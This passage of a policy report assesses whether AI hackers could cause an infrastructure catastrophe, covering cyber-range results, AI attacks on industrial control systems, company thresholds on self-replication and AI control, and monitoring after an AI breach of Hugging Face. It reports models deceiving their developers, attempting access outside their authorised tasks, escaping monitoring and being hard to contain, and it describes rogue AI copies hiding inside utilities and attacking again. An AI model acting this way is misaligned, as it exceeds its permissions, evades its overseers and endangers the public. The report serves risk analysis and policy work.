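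The most alarming estimate is that 90% of Americans would die within a year. It comes from a debate about electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy from a nuclear explosion that could disable electronics over a huge area. At a 2008 hearing, a congressman described a novel in which such an attack killed 90% of the population, and asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, who led a commission on the subject for Congress, replied that it was "in the correct range". He reasoned that the country could probably support about 30 million people as a rural economy. This rough guess assumed that modern infrastructure would stay broken. The Electric Power Research Institute, which works with the power industry, concluded in 2019 that a pulse would more likely cause a regional blackout than a months-long national one.

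*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) gives a more careful estimate of one part of the problem. It calculates that if industry stopped around the world, yields of the main crops would fall by 35% to 48% once farmers ran out of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. People now feed about a third of the world's crop calories to animals, so in principle they could make up much of the loss by eating those crops themselves, but it would be very hard to get food to cities without fuel. Hundreds of millions of people might starve, which would be one of the worst catastrophes in history, but farmers would still grow more than half as much food as they do now.

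The critics and the people who make these estimates disagree mainly about whether the power would stay off. Few people doubt that losing it for years would be terrible. Lloyd's describes how an attack could keep it off for weeks, but the study of crop yields assumes that industry has already stopped, so it provides no evidence of how likely that is.

### From the worst attack so far to a catastrophe

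The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid cut off power to 225,000 customers for at most about six hours, or no more than 1.35 million customer-hours. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated that Hurricane Maria caused the loss of 3.4 billion customer-hours, about 2,500 times as many. Even Maria is a borderline case of a catastrophe, because it killed about one in 1,100 people in Puerto Rico and the power eventually came back. Lloyd's main scenario would cost about 24 times as much as NotPetya did, and it would still end within weeks.

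That doesn't mean an attack 2,500 times as bad is impossible. Stevenson reports that criminals listed 7,561 victims on their websites in the first nine months of 2026, around 40% more than a year earlier. Many attacks have led to no catastrophe, but a few very large ones do a big share of the damage, so the worst attack in 40 years is a poor guide to the worst one possible. NotPetya, for example, came only six weeks after WannaCry and cost more than twice as much.

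An attack would probably have to hit many places at once to do lasting harm. In Maersk's recovery, up to 600 people at a time rebuilt about 49,000 computers and servers in 10 days, or about eight machines per person per day. If the CrowdStrike update had erased all the computers it crashed, 100,000 technicians working at roughly that rate could have rebuilt them in about 10 days. If an attack erased a billion computers, a million technicians would need about four months. They'd also need electricity, backups and working computers of their own, so recovery could take much longer. An AI with many copies would be well suited to attacking so many places at once.

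Damage to equipment would matter even more, because a large transformer can take two years or more to replace, while workers can close a switch within a few minutes of reaching it. Manufacturers also couldn't quickly make hundreds more transformers. No known cyberattack has destroyed a significant part of a power grid. If one did, the speed of recovery would depend on factories and shipping rather than on restoring computers.

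A failed restart could also turn a short blackout into a long one. Most power stations need electricity to start up, so after a total collapse engineers rely on the few that can start by themselves, or on power from neighbouring countries. In February 2021, the Texas grid came within five minutes of a total collapse that its operator said could have lasted for weeks or months. Engineers also have to talk to one another during a restart, and phone networks don't run for long without power. Spain and Portugal restarted their grids in less than a day, without an attacker trying to stop them.

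Attackers could also strike again whenever people repaired the damage. Ukraine's attackers took a year to return, but rogue AI copies hidden inside many utilities might attack again within hours, so they could keep the power off even without breaking any equipment. Utilities could respond by disconnecting their computers and running things by hand, as some American water systems did in 2026. This only works where enough staff still know how to run the system manually, and it's much easier for a small water system than for a national grid.

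Starting in 2022, Russia repeatedly attacked Ukraine's grid with thousands of missiles and drones, hitting many sites and destroying equipment that was hard to replace. By mid-2024, Ukraine had lost more than half of its pre-war generating capacity. People lived with long daily power cuts, and some died, but the hospitals, the government and the army kept working. Hackers would find it very hard to do as much physical damage. However, Ukraine could import electricity and get spare equipment from its allies. If an attack hit all of those countries too, they would need their spare equipment themselves.

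## How well AI systems can now attack infrastructure

The hackers who cut power to parts of Ukraine in 2015 spent months inside the utilities' networks first. AI can now do much of that kind of work by itself. The best models of late 2026 can take over a well-protected simulated company network in a day or two, for a few hundred dollars. Researchers have run far fewer tests on the computers that control physical equipment, and the results are more mixed.

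### The model Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. It set up Project Glasswing to give the model to selected organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had equally capable AI. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

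Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on a range of tests, and that its launch hadn't led to a catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program's owner doesn't want. Epoch AI assessed these two skills separately.

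Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one score and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people who thought the two models were equal had looked at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so people were searching much harder than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data that its maintainers had reportedly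 already searched with other AI tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages at finding flaws are that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

The improvement in exploits probably matters more for attacks on infrastructure, because utilities that run old software already have many known flaws.

OpenAI also restricted its Astra model, giving trusted testers first access to its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such restrictions only delay the problem, because open-weight models are catching up and nobody can restrict them after release. In 2025 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and AISI has since found a narrower gap. A lag of 6 to 10 months would mean that open-weight models match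 Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027. AISI warns, though, that the earlier gap doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat such a large jump.

### Simulated networks

AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a range whose 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for its hardest range so far.

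| Range | What it simulates | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview took it over in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Mythos Preview failed in AISI's first test but later succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model had succeeded by June |
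| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never did |

In less than eight months, the best AI result went from taking over a weak network in three of ten attempts to taking over a much stronger one every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. With only 12 runs, its true success rate could be as low as 76%, but an attacker who fails can usually try again.

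The five hours in that headline were presumably an unusually quick run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Companies typically take about 10 days to notice an intruder, so an attack at either speed could be over long before anyone responded. Ten thousand runs at $168 would cost about $1.7 million, which some criminal gangs could afford.

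But real networks have some defences that Zero Energy lacked. The simulated computers had automatic protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. The computers didn't have the latest security fixes, and AISI had to turn off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer couldn't do. The network was small, with no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that big organisations accumulate. Such equipment usually helps attackers, so in that respect a real company might be easier to break into.

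GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though it was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face in July, so Zero Energy may be harder to attack than some real companies. The comparison is loose, because hundreds of agents worked together on the Hugging Face attack and most of them ran on a different model.

The lack of a security team matters most for a rogue agent, which has to break in and stay hidden. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous abilities, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On tests of evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. GPT-6 Astra also failed against every fully hardened target. The newer model was therefore much better than the older one at breaking in, but not noticeably better at hiding.

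The models are also fast. GPT-5.5, which is already two generations old, took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to finish a task that would take a human expert about 12 hours, according to Digital Today. That is about 70 times as fast. People who argue that AI with the skill of "a competent human hacker" could cause a catastrophe are now describing something less capable than the best available models.

### Finding what cryptographers missed

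On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that help keep the internet secure. These are faults in the underlying mathematics, so anyone could have found them earlier. The companies reported them to the US government and are keeping their methods secret. They say the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

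The announcement followed a week of conflicting warnings that rattled financial markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). There had been earlier signs of this ability. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and found a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use.

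This is a good example of narrowly superhuman AI. People come to trust a cryptographic system because experts keep trying to break it and failing, so an AI that finds a new weakness in a widely used one has done something those experts hadn't managed. The statement doesn't suggest that the models are better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Turchin and Denkenberger expected AI like this. It makes the choice between "superhuman" and "merely competent" too simple, because an attacker could use an AI that is superhuman at one step of an attack and merely competent at the rest.

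Computers use cryptography to check that a software update comes from its maker, or that a command comes from someone with permission to give it. An attacker who could forge updates or commands that pass these checks might get into many kinds of system with the same method, so their variety would protect them much less. But the companies haven't said whether the new weaknesses allow this, or how much computing power an attack would need. Broken cryptography would also make less difference to some of the most vulnerable infrastructure, because a lot of old industrial equipment doesn't check who sent a command.

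### From office computers to machinery

An attacker who gets into a utility's office network still has to reach the operational technology, work out what each device does, and make it do something harmful. Mythos Preview's initial failure on Cooling Tower is little evidence about these later stages, because the model got stuck on the range's ordinary computers. It later succeeded in three of ten attempts, which shows that it could sometimes complete the whole attack. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. AISI's December results are for a company network, so they don't show how much better the newest models would do against industrial systems.

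AI systems had shown some evidence of skill with industrial systems before Mythos Preview. In a 48-hour industrial hacking competition in 2025, an AI system briefly led a field of more than 1,000 teams. It had solved 32 of the 34 challenges when its operators paused it halfway through, and it still finished sixth.

*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a larger study in which the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan an attack. Three of the models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered among the most advanced succeeded in only 18% to 32%, so a model that is advanced in other ways isn't reliably good at planning these attacks. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 5% for the best American one.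 Frenos didn't name the models, so nobody else can check whether the top three were simply the newest. The company used a fairly simple connecting program, and its co-founder thinks a better one could have raised the scores.

Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, had AI agents attack real equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents met every objective in all eight scenarios. In one case, an agent that had broken through the outer defences reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The agents hadn't seen these systems before, and they changed their approach when blocked.

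Researchers at the security company Forescout ran into much more trouble when they used Claude to adapt a known attack on one industrial controller to a different model from the same manufacturer. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the process left the controller permanently unusable. That would be a failure for an attacker who wanted to take control of a factory unnoticed, but might not be for one who only wanted to stop it.

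Frenos and Booz Allen both sell security services, so they benefit when people worry about attacks. Their results are still worth considering, but with caution about how well the tests represent a working power station. A laboratory can't include every protective device in a real plant, and some of those devices are purely mechanical, so hackers can't switch them off.

The harder problem for an attacker may be understanding the plant. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that the few attackers who reach the machinery differ mainly in whether they understand it well enough to break it. Stuxnet took years of study. AI could shorten that kind of work, since a model can read manuals for thousands of devices, but manuals don't explain how the engineers at a particular plant have connected its equipment. An AI might have to learn that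 separately at each site, although many copies could do so at the same time.

Attackers who don't understand a plant can still do damage. Industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so, as Sabin notes, even a failed attack might disrupt them. A million AI agents that know little about water or electricity could therefore cause a lot of trouble by tampering with pumps and switches. But engineers could fix most of it by restarting a device, replacing a controller or running the equipment by hand. None of these tests shows that AI could destroy large equipment at many sites, or keep the power off by attacking repeatedly.

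### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude sometimes invented login details or reported public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic published few technical details, so other security experts found it hard to judge how much of the work the AI had done.

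In August 2026, technology companies signed an open letter predicting more frequent and more complicated AI attacks in the coming months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). However, Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September experts had still not seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of flaws that software makers were fixing.

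That had begun to change by late November. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models. One such program was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October. The NCSC said these programs worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but didn't exploit new kinds of weakness. They were also easy to detect, though future versions might not be.

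Attackers are using old methods more quickly and on more targets, which is close to what people who worry about AI of ordinary competence have been predicting. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems during security tests. Martin notes that most of these models also got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

Recent attacks that reached machinery have been fairly crude too. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky say many recent attempts on industrial systems look "timid, lazy, or clumsy". In a case that Help Net Security describes, hackers got into a food plant's control system and changed the main controller's password, which locked out the plant's operators. The company that responded to the attack blamed a group directed by the Iranian state. In another case, hackers erased a controller's settings. Neither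 action required much understanding of the machinery, so an AI agent with ordinary hacking skills could probably have done the same.

The NCSC treats a serious AI attack on infrastructure as a future threat, and thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Ransomware can be very harmful, as the attack that disrupted blood testing in London showed, but criminals who want a ransom need their victims to be able to recover.

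### Whether defenders gain as much

Many defenders are using the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, received fixes for more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn. In a pilot, the British government used AI to search its own networks and found hundreds of possible problems, some of them critical. It has also budgeted £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks.

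The NCSC's annual review says that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own the systems. Defenders can monitor and change their systems and decide what counts as normal behaviour, while an attacker starts out knowing much less. But the review says defenders will have this advantage only if they invest in it.

Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, is more pessimistic about the near future. An attacking agent can easily tell whether its exploit worked, but a defending agent can't tell whether a quiet week means that its defences worked or that nobody attacked. An attacker whose exploit fails can also try another, while defenders have to act on systems that people are using, where a faulty fix may cause the kind of outage it was meant to prevent, as a CrowdStrike update did in 2024. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to approve each defensive action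 for now, which gives a fast attacker an advantage.

Chismon's view and the review's are compatible if AI helps attackers first and defenders later. The danger is greatest in between, and that period will be longest for operational technology. Many utilities are short of money and staff, and some can't test or upgrade their equipment without risking an interruption to the water or power supply. Even easy fixes can take months. In June 2025, researchers told the Spanish authorities and a maker of industrial equipment about systems exposed to the internet. More than 120 days later, some were still vulnerable, although fixing them required only a change of settings.

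Organisations that are slow to install fixes can become less safe when flaws are fixed faster elsewhere. A published fix reveals that the software had a flaw, and attackers can study the fix to work out what it was. AI can also exploit new flaws from public descriptions, as the Toronto worm did. If a bank installs a fix the next day and a pumping station installs it the next year, the pumping station spends most of that year with a flaw that any attacker can look up. AI that finds a thousand flaws a month would therefore make the bank safer while adding a thousand fixes a month to the pumping station's backlog.

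Utilities that can't keep up could disconnect their most important equipment from the internet. This wouldn't stop every attack, because Stuxnet reached computers with no internet connection, probably on a USB stick. It would also make the equipment more expensive to run, since someone may have to drive to a site to adjust a valve. But a hacker would need a separate way into each site, often with a person's help, so a million copies of an AI would be much less useful.

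## Where companies, governments and experts set the danger level

The leading AI companies publish policies listing the abilities that would lead them to add stronger safeguards to a model. They set these thresholds by judgement rather than measurement, and have commercial reasons to set them high. But the people who choose the thresholds have seen more of the models than outsiders have, and since 2023 they have changed their minds about how much self-copying matters.

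### Replication drops out of company policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that showed early signs of autonomous replication. Anthropic defined early signs as succeeding at half of a list of test tasks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* recounts that in October 2024 Anthropic reduced this trigger to a "checkpoint" that a model could reach without needing ASL-3. Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite aimed to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent, but those aims don't explain why it removed replication.

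In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic faulted the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for mentioning replication only in a parenthetical note. The original policy aimed for "containment", which covers both a model escaping and someone stealing it, while the new one covered only security. The critic conceded that the old ASL-3 rules hadn't done much about escape either.

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it moved self-replication to the "research" group of abilities in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) because the threat models for it were "not yet sufficiently mature". A research ability can't delay a release by itself, but a "tracked" ability such as hacking can. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it can measure it and describe a plausible way it could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars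 of damage. NotPetya caused about $10 billion of damage, well below that threshold.

OpenAI's definition of replication is also narrow, because it excludes hacking. The model must be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, all "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories", and hacking is one of those capabilities. An agent that spread by breaking into computers, as Palisade's did, would therefore count as a cybersecurity risk. The replication category covers only agents that spread in other ways, for example by renting servers with money they had earned.

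Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that defending only against moves one can describe in detail is "doomed", especially for replication. The Toronto worm partly supports him, since it worked out a different attack for each machine. But a company can't easily test for a danger that nobody has described, and OpenAI did promise to keep studying replication.

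Google DeepMind's first safety framework, in May 2024, had a threshold for models that could obtain resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The next version, in February 2025, dropped it. By April 2025, all three companies had downgraded or removed replication, before their models were any good at it. There were hardly any self-copying models to study, so the companies weren't reacting to evidence that such models were harmless.

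### AI research and hacking take its place

Companies now pay more attention to AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic (2026) sets its threshold at AI that makes AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they did from 2018 to 2024. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based this on the models it expects to build rather than the ones it has. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

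A model that speeds up research is dangerous mainly because of what it might lead to, so this threshold fits Bostrom's and MIRI's view of the danger better than Karnofsky's. Some researchers think replication matters for the same reason. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 20 experts and shares two authors with the Fudan replication study. It compares agents that escape onto the internet to "ticking time bombs", which might become extremely dangerous only after months or years of improving themselves. On this view, copies that stayed at the level of a competent hacker wouldn't be the main worry.

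OpenAI's rules on hacking, by contrast, imply that a narrowly superhuman AI could be enough. Their top threshold, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a goal. OpenAI wrote that this could lead to catastrophe if a single attacker hacked military or industrial systems. The model wouldn't have to be better than people at anything except hacking.

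Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and by 1 September it was confident that Astra was. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI paused some of the work, and 25 days after its first warning it concluded that Astra was safe enough for a restricted release.

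The framework may have worked, since OpenAI delayed the model and improved its safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, tested the model and decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The attack on Hugging Face also shows that a model can do real damage below the threshold. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, a level lower, at "High".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, has separate tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the top tier if it is "superior to the most expert humans" on most complex projects and can work alone for long periods without anyone reliably detecting that it is evading control. One of OpenAI's examples is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which is close to what METR means by rogue replication. OpenAI calls most of these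 tiers exploratory.

OpenAI sets the danger level for catastrophic hacking at narrowly superhuman ability, and for the worst loss of control at broadly superhuman ability. Palisade's results don't contradict OpenAI's judgement about loss of control, because the targets in Palisade's tests had no countermeasures.

### Red lines drawn by scientists and governments

Replication has kept more of its original importance outside the companies. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Governments addressed replication at a summit in Seoul, and the European Union addressed it in a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI.

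| Statement | The capability, in its own words | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Beijing, March 2024 | To "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | Nothing. The scientists said no AI system should be able to do this |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission" | Nothing binding. 27 countries and the EU recognised it as a possible source of severe risk |
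| EU code of practice, July 2025 | "self-replication", one of several possible causes of loss of control | Companies that sign must assess and manage the risk of losing control |

Only the scientists drew a true red line, and it is very low. Their rule on self-copying covers what an AI is able to do, regardless of the harm that follows, and doesn't mention superhuman intelligence. They drew a similar line for AI that can carry out cyberattacks by itself and cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". On a strict reading, several open-weight models have already crossed the first line, because they copied themselves without human help, although people told them to do it.

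Nobody had the authority to act when the line was crossed. The companies had also made promises at Seoul, but each could choose the thresholds at which a risk became intolerable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could therefore all downgrade self-replication as a risk without breaking their promises.

The European code has more force, because companies can use it to show that they are complying with EU law. OpenAI's governance framework defines loss of control in nearly the same words as the code, as people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". But it omits self-replication, which the code lists among the possible causes, and lists self-improvement twice. This may be careless editing, but it fits the direction company policies have been moving.

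The International AI Safety Report doesn't set a red line because governments asked for a summary of the evidence without policy recommendations. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a severe loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. That was before Palisade's tests, the Toronto worm and the attack on Hugging Face.

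The scientists and the companies may disagree mainly about when to act, and less about how dangerous replication is. A red line is most useful if people draw it before the danger arrives, since a population of self-copying agents would be hard to recall. But a company that holds back every model that crosses an early warning line will lose customers to competitors that don't. People may also stop taking the line seriously if it is so low that models cross it without causing harm.

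### What the events of 2026 changed

On 2 December, the latest version of its policy listed by Anthropic (2026) was the one that took effect on 8 July. That was three days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and three months before Anthropic's researchers warned that small models might soon spread across household devices. So Anthropic had not revised the policy in response to either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists five recent changes to the policy, which concern AI research, biological and chemical weapons, and how the company writes and reviews its risk reports, but not replication.

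Anthropic is still studying the subject, however. Zhou and Freeman called autonomous replication a "longstanding concern" that improving models were making more realistic. This public warning is a little odd, since the ability no longer triggers Anthropic's own safeguards. One explanation is that guarding its own models would do little to reduce the danger, because the models most likely to spread this way are other companies' open models.

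OpenAI changed much more, though mainly in how it trains and tests its models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its newest models, stricter isolation from the internet, and automatic monitoring of every token that the most capable models produce during training and tests with tools. If the monitoring finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

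*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the escaped model had gone unmonitored because OpenAI underestimated what it could do. Any policy that adds safeguards only at a threshold has this weakness, because a model that people underestimate can pass the threshold without getting the safeguards.

OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Its announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September dealt with hacking, monitoring and training, and didn't mention replication. That focus was reasonable after the attack on Hugging Face, in which no model is known to have copied itself. The new monitoring might also catch an agent trying to copy its weights out of the company, but it wouldn't stop someone from downloading an open-weight model and telling it to spread.

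### How long the distinction will matter

AI might soon become superhuman at nearly everything, which could make the dangers of merely competent AI seem less important. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). It puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. All the forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

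The forecast changed mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Anthropic's statement to investors somewhat supports this estimate, though it too is based partly on models that don't exist yet. Since the forecast moved this far in one update, it could easily move again.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast it changes the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

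Their argument is only partly reassuring about hacking. The success of a break-in is easy to check, so hacking is among the tasks where AI is improving fastest, while keeping a rogue AI population running for years is much more open-ended. Slow institutions could also reduce or increase the danger. A water company is safer if it takes ten years to let AI run its pumps, but not if it is just as slow to install security fixes.

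Even if the AI Futures Project is right, anyone who has downloaded a less capable open-weight model can keep using it after superhuman AI arrives. Defenders might by then have superhuman help finding every flaw in a pumping station, but the station's owner could still refuse to pay for a new controller.

### Models that companies have held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026), the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

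Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the first version of Astra its "most aligned model to date" in *Path to Astra* (2026). In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get into systems outside its task 56% of the time, while Astra never had. A later version of a well-behaved model can therefore behave worse, so a company needs to test each new version's tendency to misbehave. OpenAI caught the problem before release and brought out GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That month, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

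On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. According to the article, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the companies can fix this, while others think training should stop. "Many" is imprecise, and outsiders can't check the tests. But these employees know the models well, and their employers would rather they didn't say this.

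Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. However, the employees' fears are about the most capable models, so they are weak evidence on whether a million competent hackers would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

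Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that a model's ability alone determines how dangerous it is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. This argument applies less well to open-weight models, which nobody can hold back after release.

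OpenAI has nevertheless proposed thresholds based on how far AI systems exceed human abilities. It wants AI developers to agree on these limits and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI hasn't specified where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to do to pass it.
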